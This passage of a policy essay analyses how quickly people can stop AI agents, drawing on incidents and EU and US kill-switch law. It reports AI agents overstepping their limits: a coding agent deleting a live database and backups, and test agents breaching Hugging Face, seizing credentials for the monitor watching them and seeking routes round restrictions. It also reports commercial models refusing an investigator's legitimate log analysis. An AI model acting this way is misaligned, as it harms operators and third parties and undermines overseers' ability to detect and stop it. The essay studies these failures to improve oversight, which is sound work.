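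On 22 June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss later additions to the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday can face claims under California law even over people and jobs outside the state, because it allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Lin also kept a claim that the software treats things such as gaps in employment as signs of disability. Workday says the allegations are false and its tools assess only qualifications.

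The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of people, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday is liable.

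The disputed features match and rank applicants, so they are simpler than an AI agent that chooses its own steps. The legal theory also depends on the job employers gave Workday and has little to do with who could have stopped the software. It would apply even to a supplier whose customers could switch the feature off at any time.

The employers could still be liable even if the applicants win. Mills notes that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. In a Massachusetts housing case that Mukherjee and Chang discuss, the judge let claims proceed against both SafeRent, which scored prospective tenants, and a landlord that used the scores. SafeRent later settled and agreed that, for five years, it would withhold its scores for many applicants with housing vouchers.

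### Objections from developers and suppliers

Developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The EU AI Act requires them to give suppliers information about a model's testing and limits, but Reed and colleagues point out that a developer probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The UK taskforce was similarly reluctant to hold general-purpose developers responsible for unforeseeable uses. A developer therefore has a good defence if it is blamed for not knowing how much solvent one warehouse can hold, but not if the model often misreads quantities, because the developer can discover that without knowing what any customer buys.

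Deployers also choose what an agent can reach. At PocketOS, someone other than the coding agent's developer had left a powerful access token in an unrelated file. A supplier can ship its product with narrow permissions, but it can't stop customers from widening them without taking that choice away, which many would resent.

If suppliers paid for everything, deployers would have less reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a $5,000 list of permitted products prevented $60,000 a year in expected fire losses. A printing company that never had to pay for fires next door would save $5,000 by dropping the list, though it might keep the list to protect its own warehouse.

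Careful customers would also subsidise careless ones. Suppose 1,600 of the supplier's 2,000 customers each cause $100 of expected harm a year, and the other 400 each cause $2,100. The total is $1 million, so a supplier that must pay for all of it has to charge each customer an extra $500 a year. Careful customers then pay five times the expected harm they cause, while careless ones pay less than a quarter of theirs. The supplier could charge more for riskier permissions, but only if it can see how its customers use the agent.

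Upstream liability may also favour large developers, because they can spread the cost of testing, lawyers and insurance over more sales. The EU directive makes a small concession by letting a very small software company agree with a manufacturer that uses its component that the manufacturer won't pass claims back. But leaving losses with deployers similarly favours large ones, since a bank can afford thorough testing that a small printing firm can't.

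Most of these objections are stronger against making the supplier pay for everything than against making it pay a share. A court could hold the company responsible for having no product list and the supplier responsible for providing no pause button. But if the seller accepted the solvent order within seconds, the supplier would still have a defence, because a pause button would have made no difference.

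## Whether an alert leaves time to act

A button that pauses an agent prevents harm only if a person or program uses it in time. The response time is the sum of the times needed to detect the problem (D), decide what to do about it (C) and make the stop take effect (S).

Some harm happens all at once. If it comes H minutes after the harmful action starts, a stop prevents it only if

D + C + S < H

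Suppose the purchasing agent orders too much solvent. The seller accepts cancellations until it loads its lorry two hours later, so H is 120 minutes. The company's monitor sends an alert within seconds, but whether the company can still cancel depends on when someone reads it.

| Stage | Order at 10:00 | Order at 03:00, nobody on call | Order at 03:00, someone on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager sees the alert | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
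| The manager decides to cancel | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The seller cancels the order | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Response time | 30 minutes | 5 hours 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Before the lorry is loaded? | Yes | No | Yes |

At night, a faster monitor would save the company a few seconds, while having someone on call would save it four and a half hours.

Other harm builds up for as long as the agent keeps going. If it builds at a steady rate r, the loss is roughly

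L ≈ r × (D + C + S)

Suppose a company needs 5 minutes to detect the fault that makes its agent buy a $600 pallet of paper every minute, and 10 more to decide what to do. The agent's access token then takes an hour to expire. The response time is 75 minutes and the loss is $45,000. Detecting the fault after one minute instead of five would save $2,400, while using tokens that expire after five minutes would save $33,000. The company gains most by shortening its slowest stage, which here is waiting for the token to expire.

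The formula understates the loss if the fault speeds up. It also assumes that the monitor detects every fault. Suppose the monitor misses one fault in five, and each missed fault runs for ten hours until staff arrive in the morning and costs $360,000. The average loss per fault then rises from $45,000 to $108,000, and two thirds of it comes from the missed faults.

Anthropic tested its monitoring for sabotage on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time. These figures come from a report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic designed the attacks for the test. They show that an attack can end before anyone responds, but not how often a monitor would miss an ordinary purchasing mistake.

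### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a car rental software company, had almost no time to respond when its coding agent deleted its live database. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its attached backups in a single request to the company's cloud host, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a 30-hour outage followed.

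In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, recalls notifying Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That was fast for a person, but the deletion took only about nine seconds. An automatic monitor might have failed too. Railway's system carried out the deletion as soon as it received the request, so an alert triggered by the request would have left little or nothing to stop.

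A narrower access token could have prevented the deletion. Crane says PocketOS had created the token the agent used for routine work on its web domains, and would never have stored it if the company had known it could also delete live data. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that Railway offers several kinds of token. This one gave access to everything in the account, while others give access to only one project, or one environment within it, such as a test copy. Railway would have refused the agent's request if the token had been limited to an environment other than the live one. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design did not make the right choice obvious.

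Limiting a token to one project might not be enough if the agent has to work on the live system. In that case, it is better to limit which actions the token allows, so that the agent can, for example, change domain settings but can't delete data.

Railway has since added another hard limit. Its dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and the delay now also covers deletion requests that software sends directly to Railway. This raises H from nine seconds to two days without speeding up detection, decision or stopping, so a founder who notices a deletion within ten minutes has ample time to undo it. A company that can't make its staff faster can often slow the harm in the same way, for instance by having its bank hold large payments overnight.

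Railway later recovered the data. Crane had believed that the most recent usable backup was three months old, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps emergency copies off site. Recovery reduced the lasting damage, but PocketOS still lost a day. The deletion happened all at once, while the cost of the outage grew every hour. If the outage cost PocketOS $1,000 an hour, the total was $30,000, and an alert ten minutes earlier would have saved at most about $170, far less than faster recovery would have saved.

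### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had much more time. Its agents breached parts of Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists signs its staff and monitoring tools had detected from late May onwards.

| Date | What came to light | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
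|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | An internal team | Agents kept using the message board |
| 27 June | Scanning of OpenAI's internal research network | A security monitoring tool, then the responders on call | The responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken over an internal service, which had crashed the night before | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
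| 16 July | An intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced it publicly | OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to check on its own data |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving internal accounts | A security monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Responders correctly traced it to the test that caused it, so detection had succeeded, but they decided to let the test continue. OpenAI does not explain why, but staff could easily mistake real hacking for normal behaviour in a test of hacking skills.

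Communication within the company also failed. A team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about it or understand what it meant. They treated the crash as a security problem in one service, repaired that service and restarted the tests. Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

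This failure differs from the one at PocketOS, and it is awkward for both sides of the argument about safeguards. Supporters of monitoring can point out that the monitors worked, and opponents can answer that this did not help Hugging Face. But OpenAI could also have stopped the tests, since it ran the agents on infrastructure it controlled. Despite having both observability and control, it let the test run on 27 June, and after cutting the agents off on 5 July it let hacking tests resume four days before the breach.

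Even then, responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert at 12:03. At 14:43, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with later alerts, so a slow response to one alert could also delay the next detection.

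The harm continued after 17:37. An agent had created an administrator account that afternoon, and responders did not delete it until 00:55 the next morning. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work involving the main family of models was shut down, but staff then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The time a stop needs to take effect, S, runs until the last copy stops.

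All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend, and the breach began on a Saturday. Three alerts are too few to prove that staffing was the problem, but Hugging Face evidently saw a weakness in its own arrangements. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and that the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

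Hugging Face also ran into an unexpected delay when it tried to use AI models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A company that plans to use AI to investigate its alerts should therefore test in advance whether the model will do the work.

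### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it responds. Its monitors now read the reasoning agents write as they work, as well as their actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity surfacing. For the most severe alerts, the system pages someone at any hour. Axios also reports that responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

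The important change is that, under the new rule, a test that sets off a severe alert stops unless someone shows that the alert was wrong. On 27 June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. The responders could not have shown that the alert was wrong, because the scanning was real. But the new rule might not have applied. OpenAI gives the breach of a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert, and someone might have classed scanning of an internal network as less severe.

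The full response can also take longer than 30 minutes. If notification and checking each take the full half hour, an hour passes before anyone starts to stop the agents. Alex Goryachev, a consultant who advises organisations on AI governance, notes in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026) that the 30 minutes cover checking the alert, and that OpenAI has not stated a total time from first alert to stopped agent.

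OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running at the time, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If notifying the team and checking the alert had taken an hour, the team would still have had more than 23 hours to stop the agents. At PocketOS, the deletion took 9 seconds, and checking an alert would alone have taken 30 minutes.

The Hugging Face attack gave defenders time because it took many steps over several days, and almost any of them could have exposed the agents. The deletion at PocketOS took one step, which looked to Railway like any other authorised request. A 30-minute window suits harm that builds over many steps. To prevent harm done in a single step, a company needs a limit in place before the agent acts.

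The time left to act also depends on how early the alert comes. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were preparing the decisive attack at 03:12 UTC on 11 July and got secret data out of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38. If the first alert had been about that preparation, the response would have had to fit into 86 minutes. An hour for notification and checking would have left 26 minutes to stop every agent involved, and OpenAI needed far longer than that on 19 July.

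OpenAI's statement about the extra day deserves some caution because it is the company's own reconstruction of an event whose outcome it already knew. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitor should do well on that incident but may do worse on a new one. A page would also only have given staff another chance to decide, like the one they had on 27 June.

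Pausing by default also costs money and, like checking orders, is worthwhile only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If idle computers and lost work cost $50,000 and a breach would cost $10 million, pausing makes sense if the chance of a breach is above 0.5%. A strict default is therefore reasonable where the possible harm is severe, but it would be a poor rule for paper orders, where a pause might cost more than the mistake.

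False alarms also use up responders' time. If each one takes 30 minutes to check, one responder can handle at most 16 in an eight-hour shift. If more arrive, the company must pause the work it can't check, hire more people or let responders rush. Rushing would bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among its testers.

Automation can shorten some of the stages. OpenAI is working on systems that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for a human decision. Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch applies to a later stage, after someone has noticed the problem and given the order to stop. According to Axios, it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

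### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock markets have a longer record of software acting faster than its owners can react. Regulators investigated failures of trading programs that, though not AI agents, placed orders without a person approving each one.

On 1 August 2012 the software that the US broker Knight Capital used to send customers' orders to the market malfunctioned. According to the SEC, the federal securities regulator, it sent out millions of orders while processing 212 small ones. In 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

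Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute that the fault lasted. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions, so the average is only a rough guide. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. A rule that gave staff 30 minutes to check for a false alarm could have cost about $307 million.

Knight's systems sent automatic emails identifying an error in the software before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. According to Advisor.ca, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. As with the message board at OpenAI, the information existed in the company but did not reach someone who understood it and could stop the system.

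Once trading began, Knight's technical staff tried to find and fix the fault while the software kept sending orders, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. When losses grow by millions a minute, people need to stop the system before they investigate, even though they naturally want to understand a problem before shutting down a business over it.

Knight had a tool for monitoring its financial risk but had not connected it to the system that placed orders, so orders continued after the firm exceeded its own capital limits. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute. A $300 million limit that automatically blocked further orders would have taken effect after about two minutes.

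Two years earlier, the SEC had adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, to prevent such losses. It covers brokers that have access to US stock markets or give it to customers. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* explains that the rule is meant to stop brokers from endangering themselves, other firms and the market. Knight paid $12 million in October 2013 to settle the first case under the rule. The SEC (2013) found that the firm had lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked.

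The SEC expected Knight to have controls as well as monitoring. It criticized the firm for not comparing the orders leaving its software with the orders customers had placed. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a crude comparison would have found the fault almost at once. The SEC also criticized Knight's financial controls, which could not prevent orders that took the firm over its capital limits. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists, among the relevant safeguards, controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

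A printing company could copy most of this. Its ordering system could compare the number of pallets the agent orders with the number the stock system calls for, and refuse the order if they differ too much. This is harder for agents with less uniform work, such as answering customers or editing code, because their actions can't be added up the way a broker can add up orders in dollars.

### Blocks and warnings at Citigroup

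In May 2022 a human trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the order wrongly. Global Trading's *FCA fines Citi £27.8m for systems and controls failures* reports that the resulting basket was worth $444 billion. Citigroup had several controls between the trader and the market, and they worked very differently.

| Control | What it did |
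|---|---|
| Automatic blocks on parts of the basket | Stopped $255 billion |
| A block that would reject the whole basket | Did not exist |
| A pop-up warning | Let the trader override it without scrolling down to read every alert |
| Real-time monitoring | Passed on alerts about the trades too slowly |
| A trading algorithm that sold in portions over the day | Received $189 billion and had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled |

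The automatic blocks stopped more than half of the basket before it could do harm, but the warning stopped none of it because the trader could dismiss it unread. Markets Media's *Citi Fined £61.6m for Fat Finger Trade* reports these findings by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority about the warning, the monitoring and the missing block.

The algorithm that sold the shares split the order into portions to sell over the rest of the day. Its purpose was not to catch mistakes, but splitting the order made what could have been a sudden loss gradual. When the trader cancelled, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the shares it had received, according to the news site FIN (2024). That was still 24 times as much as the trader had meant to sell, and some European share indices briefly fell.

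The trader could cancel in time only because the sales were slow. A purchasing agent could have similar protection if its ordering system released large orders in stages, such as four pallets at a time, an hour apart. A 40-pallet order would then take nine hours to go out in full, and a manager who noticed after two and a half hours could still cancel 28 pallets.

In May 2024, the UK's FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, reduced from £39.7 million because the firm agreed to settle. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists a breach of a rule requiring firms to have effective systems and risk controls for algorithmic trading. A financial firm can therefore face a penalty for weak controls even after a person has stopped the trade.

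The trading cases are a good guide to ordinary faults in AI agents, such as a purchasing agent that confuses bundles with pallets. They are a weaker guide to agents that work against the people trying to stop them. Citigroup's trader wanted to cancel as soon as the mistake was clear, and the trading algorithm did not resist, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for ways around restrictions.

### What incident reports should record

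These cases were serious enough to attract investigators or publicity. Mistakes caught early, such as a wrong order that a manager cancels after five minutes, rarely make the news, so these cases are a poor guide to how often an alert comes in time.

Asking companies whether they can stop their agents also would not show whether an alert leaves time to act. OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June but chose not to, so it could truthfully have answered yes to that question. The AI Agent Index relies on public information, which was missing for more than half of its safety-related fields. Even where a company documents a stop button, that does not show how long anyone takes to use it.

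Better evidence would come from incident reports that give the time at which

- the agent began the harmful action
- the first sign of it appeared in any log, message or alert
- a person or program able to stop the agent learned of it
- that person or program decided to stop the agent
- the last affected agent or copy stopped
- the harm became impossible to reverse, if it did.

OpenAI's report comes closer than most to showing how the time after an alert was spent. For 19 July, it records when the alert was raised and when responders began stopping the tests, five and a half hours later. It does not record when someone first read the alert or decided to stop the tests, so a reader can't tell how much of that time was spent waiting and how much investigating. More staff on call would shorten the wait, and a stricter default would shorten the investigation.

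Reports should also cover false alarms and the incidents that staff stopped in time. Without them, researchers can't calculate what share of alerts leads to a successful stop or estimate the losses from unnecessary pauses. Researchers would also need to know how many agents were running and what work those agents did, because results from coding tools may not apply to purchasing.

Average response times would hide the responses that come too late. Suppose a company responds to four alerts out of five in 5 minutes and to the fifth, which comes at night, in three hours. If harm becomes irreversible after an hour, the average of 40 minutes looks safe, but the company responds too late to one alert in five. For each kind of action, the company needs to compare the whole range of its response times with the time harm takes to become irreversible.

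The printing company can start collecting these figures before it has an incident. Goryachev recommends running a real test to measure how many minutes it takes to stop an agent after an alert. The company could arrange with a friendly seller for its agent to place a fake order for forty pallets at three on a Sunday morning, without telling anyone on the night rota, and time how long the cancellation takes to arrive.

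## Whether the law can require a working means of stopping

The printing company would run that drill by choice. The EU rules that come closest to requiring one do not apply until December 2027, and they probably won't cover an agent that buys paper. Since July 2026, members of the US Congress have introduced several bills on controlling or shutting down AI, but the main state laws on advanced AI rely on published plans, incident reports and audits.

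The phrase "kill switch" covers three legal arrangements that are easy to confuse.

| Arrangement | Who decides to stop | What stops | Closest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployer's duty to stop its own agent | The company using the agent | One agent, or all of that company's agents | EU AI Act, Article 26 (adopted, not yet applicable) |
| A developer's duty to be able to shut down a model | The company that runs the model | The model, for some or all customers | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed, US) |
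| A state's power to order a shutdown | A minister or an agency | Whatever the order covers | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed, US); US export controls (used in June 2026) |

If the purchasing agent orders forty pallets by mistake, the printing company has to stop one agent within minutes, and a government's power over the underlying model doesn't help. If the model starts attacking other companies' computers, the developer can shut it down faster than thousands of deployers can switch off their own agents. The government's power matters when a developer could stop its model but refuses to, or hasn't noticed the problem.

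### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override or reverse the system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state".

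A button that stops an agent after it pays an invoice but before it records the payment would arguably fail that test. But the Act requires these abilities only as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no response time. The article requires an approval gate only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

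Most business agents will fall outside Article 14, because it covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. It is also generally high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from that annex.

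| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buys paper and solvent | Probably not | Annex III does not list purchasing |
| Writes and deploys code, as at PocketOS | Probably not | Annex III does not list software development |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Employment |
| Closes valves to prevent leaks in a city's gas supply | Yes | Safety component in critical infrastructure |
| Does any office task, with no clear limits on its use | Probably | Its intended purpose includes high-risk uses |

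The category is narrow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, explains that a system has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An agent that buys solvent can cause a fire, but it has no safety function because it isn't intended to prevent fires.

The last row of the table comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a developer presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law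 firm DLA Piper (2026).

Under the draft, a supplier probably couldn't avoid Article 14 by splitting a hiring agent into several helpers that each do a small part of the job, because the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission would assess linked systems as a whole. Adding a person to approve the results wouldn't avoid it either, since the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

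A deployer can also take on the developer's duties. If the printing company used its purchasing agent to screen job applicants, it would be changing the agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The company would then count as the provider and be responsible for building in a means of stopping the agent.

#### Postponed six days before the deadline

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July and postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for those systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the reason.

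Developers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which could include teaching people how to stop an agent. National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can start only once each country has set up its authority.

Older systems get a further exemption. If a supplier starts selling a hiring agent in November 2027, neither article will cover it until its design changes significantly. Suppliers update agents often, so there will probably be disputes about which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

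### When a deployer must suspend its agent

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that the deployer must keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

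Reed and colleagues read most of Article 26 as requiring care rather than results. A deployer must have a monitoring system but does not have to guarantee that it will prevent harm. They consider the duty to suspend, however, absolute. If a manager learns that the company's hiring agent has been rejecting everyone who took parental leave, then on their reading the company must stop using the agent, even if it has kept good records of its monitoring. How a breach would affect a rejected applicant's claim for damages is a separate question.

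If the supplier offers no pause button, the company may still be able to suspend use by disconnecting the agent from its applicant database. But the duty to suspend use starts only when the company has reason to suspect a risk, so a company that detects problems late will stop late. Article 26 sets no deadline in minutes or hours for the suspension. It is also unclear whether the company can comply by starting no new runs or must interrupt those under way.

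Reed and colleagues worry that such detailed rules turn compliance into box-ticking. A company could record that its hiring agent has a stop button and a trained supervisor without finding out whether the supervisor can stop the agent at night.

IMDA's voluntary framework in Singapore covers a wider range of agents because it is not limited to a list of high-risk uses. It is as relevant to a purchasing agent as to a hiring agent, and it recommends planning how to take a malfunctioning agent offline. A company that ignores this advice breaks no law, although a court elsewhere might treat the guidance as evidence of what careful companies do.

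### From California's shutdown duty to published plans

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" in place before training began. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would not have had to stop copies that other people had downloaded and were running.

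Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The EU mostly classifies AI systems by use rather than size, so a small model that ranks job applicants can be high-risk while a huge one that writes code may not be.

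The state laws that followed are milder, and the federal proposals are at an early stage.

| Measure | Status | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Ability to shut down a model fully |
| SB 53, California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports, usually within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
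| SB 315, Illinois | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, federal | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Ability to shut down a model; government power to order it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, federal | Introduced 15 September 2026 | Government standards and guidelines for controlling agents |
| AI Emergency Button Act, federal | Introduced 24 September 2026 | Human control of complex AI systems, in its sponsor's description |

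SB 53 does not require developers to shut down a dangerous model, but it can make a developer's own promise to do so enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it would respond to a critical safety incident, and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. If the framework promises to shut down a dangerous model within an hour, California can penalise the developer for failing to try, but there is little to enforce if it promises only to "assess the situation". Illinois's audits could help show whether developers keep such promises, but an auditor who checks only documents will not learn whether the shutdown works.

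### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In August, Lieu called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year. In October, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) still described it and the two September bills as proposals.

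The bill would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have required more than $100 million worth of computing power. The bill would not cover the printing company or most suppliers of purchasing software. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

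A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from responding, cut off particular accounts and shut the model down altogether. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. An incident would qualify if the AI system

- did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
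- hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of this counts as a covered incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test of their hacking skills, so OpenAI could have argued that the exception applied. The government could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were outside it. Congress could settle the point by stating that the exception ends when an agent leaves the test environment.

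Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, if a covered incident occurred. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. But the bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, so a company could comply and still take far longer to shut the model down than the harm took to occur.

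Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the maximum penalty would be roughly fifteen times that. A company earning $30 billion a year makes about $82 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to obey while it contested the order. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which may worry the largest companies more than the fine.

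### Who gives the order, and what it stops

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left three things "dangerously unclear": who may use a kill switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. The House bill partly clarifies each.

It authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security to give the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. No judge has to approve the order first. The company can ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, but has to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. This process is fast enough for an emergency, but a mistaken order could stay in force for a week or more.

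One reason for caution about giving officials a shutdown power is that an official with a grudge could use it to retaliate. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

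An order to restrict access to an AI model can cut off more users than it names. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so the order in effect shut down both models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it.

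The bill is weakest on when an order is justified. Ten deaths is a clear threshold, but "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" could describe many software faults. A lawyer could call the PocketOS deletion a loss-of-control scenario, although shutting down the whole model in response would be hard to defend as proportionate. The Secretary can also give an order only once an incident "has occurred", so officials with strong evidence that an attack would begin tomorrow could not give one unless an earlier incident already qualified.

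Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Lieu's answer that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models. The June order strengthens this argument. If officials can already shut down a model through a law written for another purpose, a statute with defined incidents, reports to Congress and a right of appeal could restrain them as well as empower them. But it would restrain officials only if the government stopped using export controls as a substitute, which the bill does not require.

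ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from a group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, argues that companies and governments both need the power to stop AI systems. A developer that sees a serious problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach the right person there and persuade them to act. The Hugging Face case partly supports this, because OpenAI began stopping its tests only three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. But even OpenAI had not yet connected its tests to the intrusion, so an official with the power to stop them might not have known which company to call.

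The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the reasoning that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States. This is a serious objection to relying on a British power to shut down models. Britain could order a foreign developer to stop serving British customers, but the model would keep running elsewhere and could still attack British computers. The objection is much weaker against requiring British companies to be able to stop their own agents, because a printing company in Leeds, for example, can cancel its agent's credentials wherever the developer is.

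### Models that run in many places

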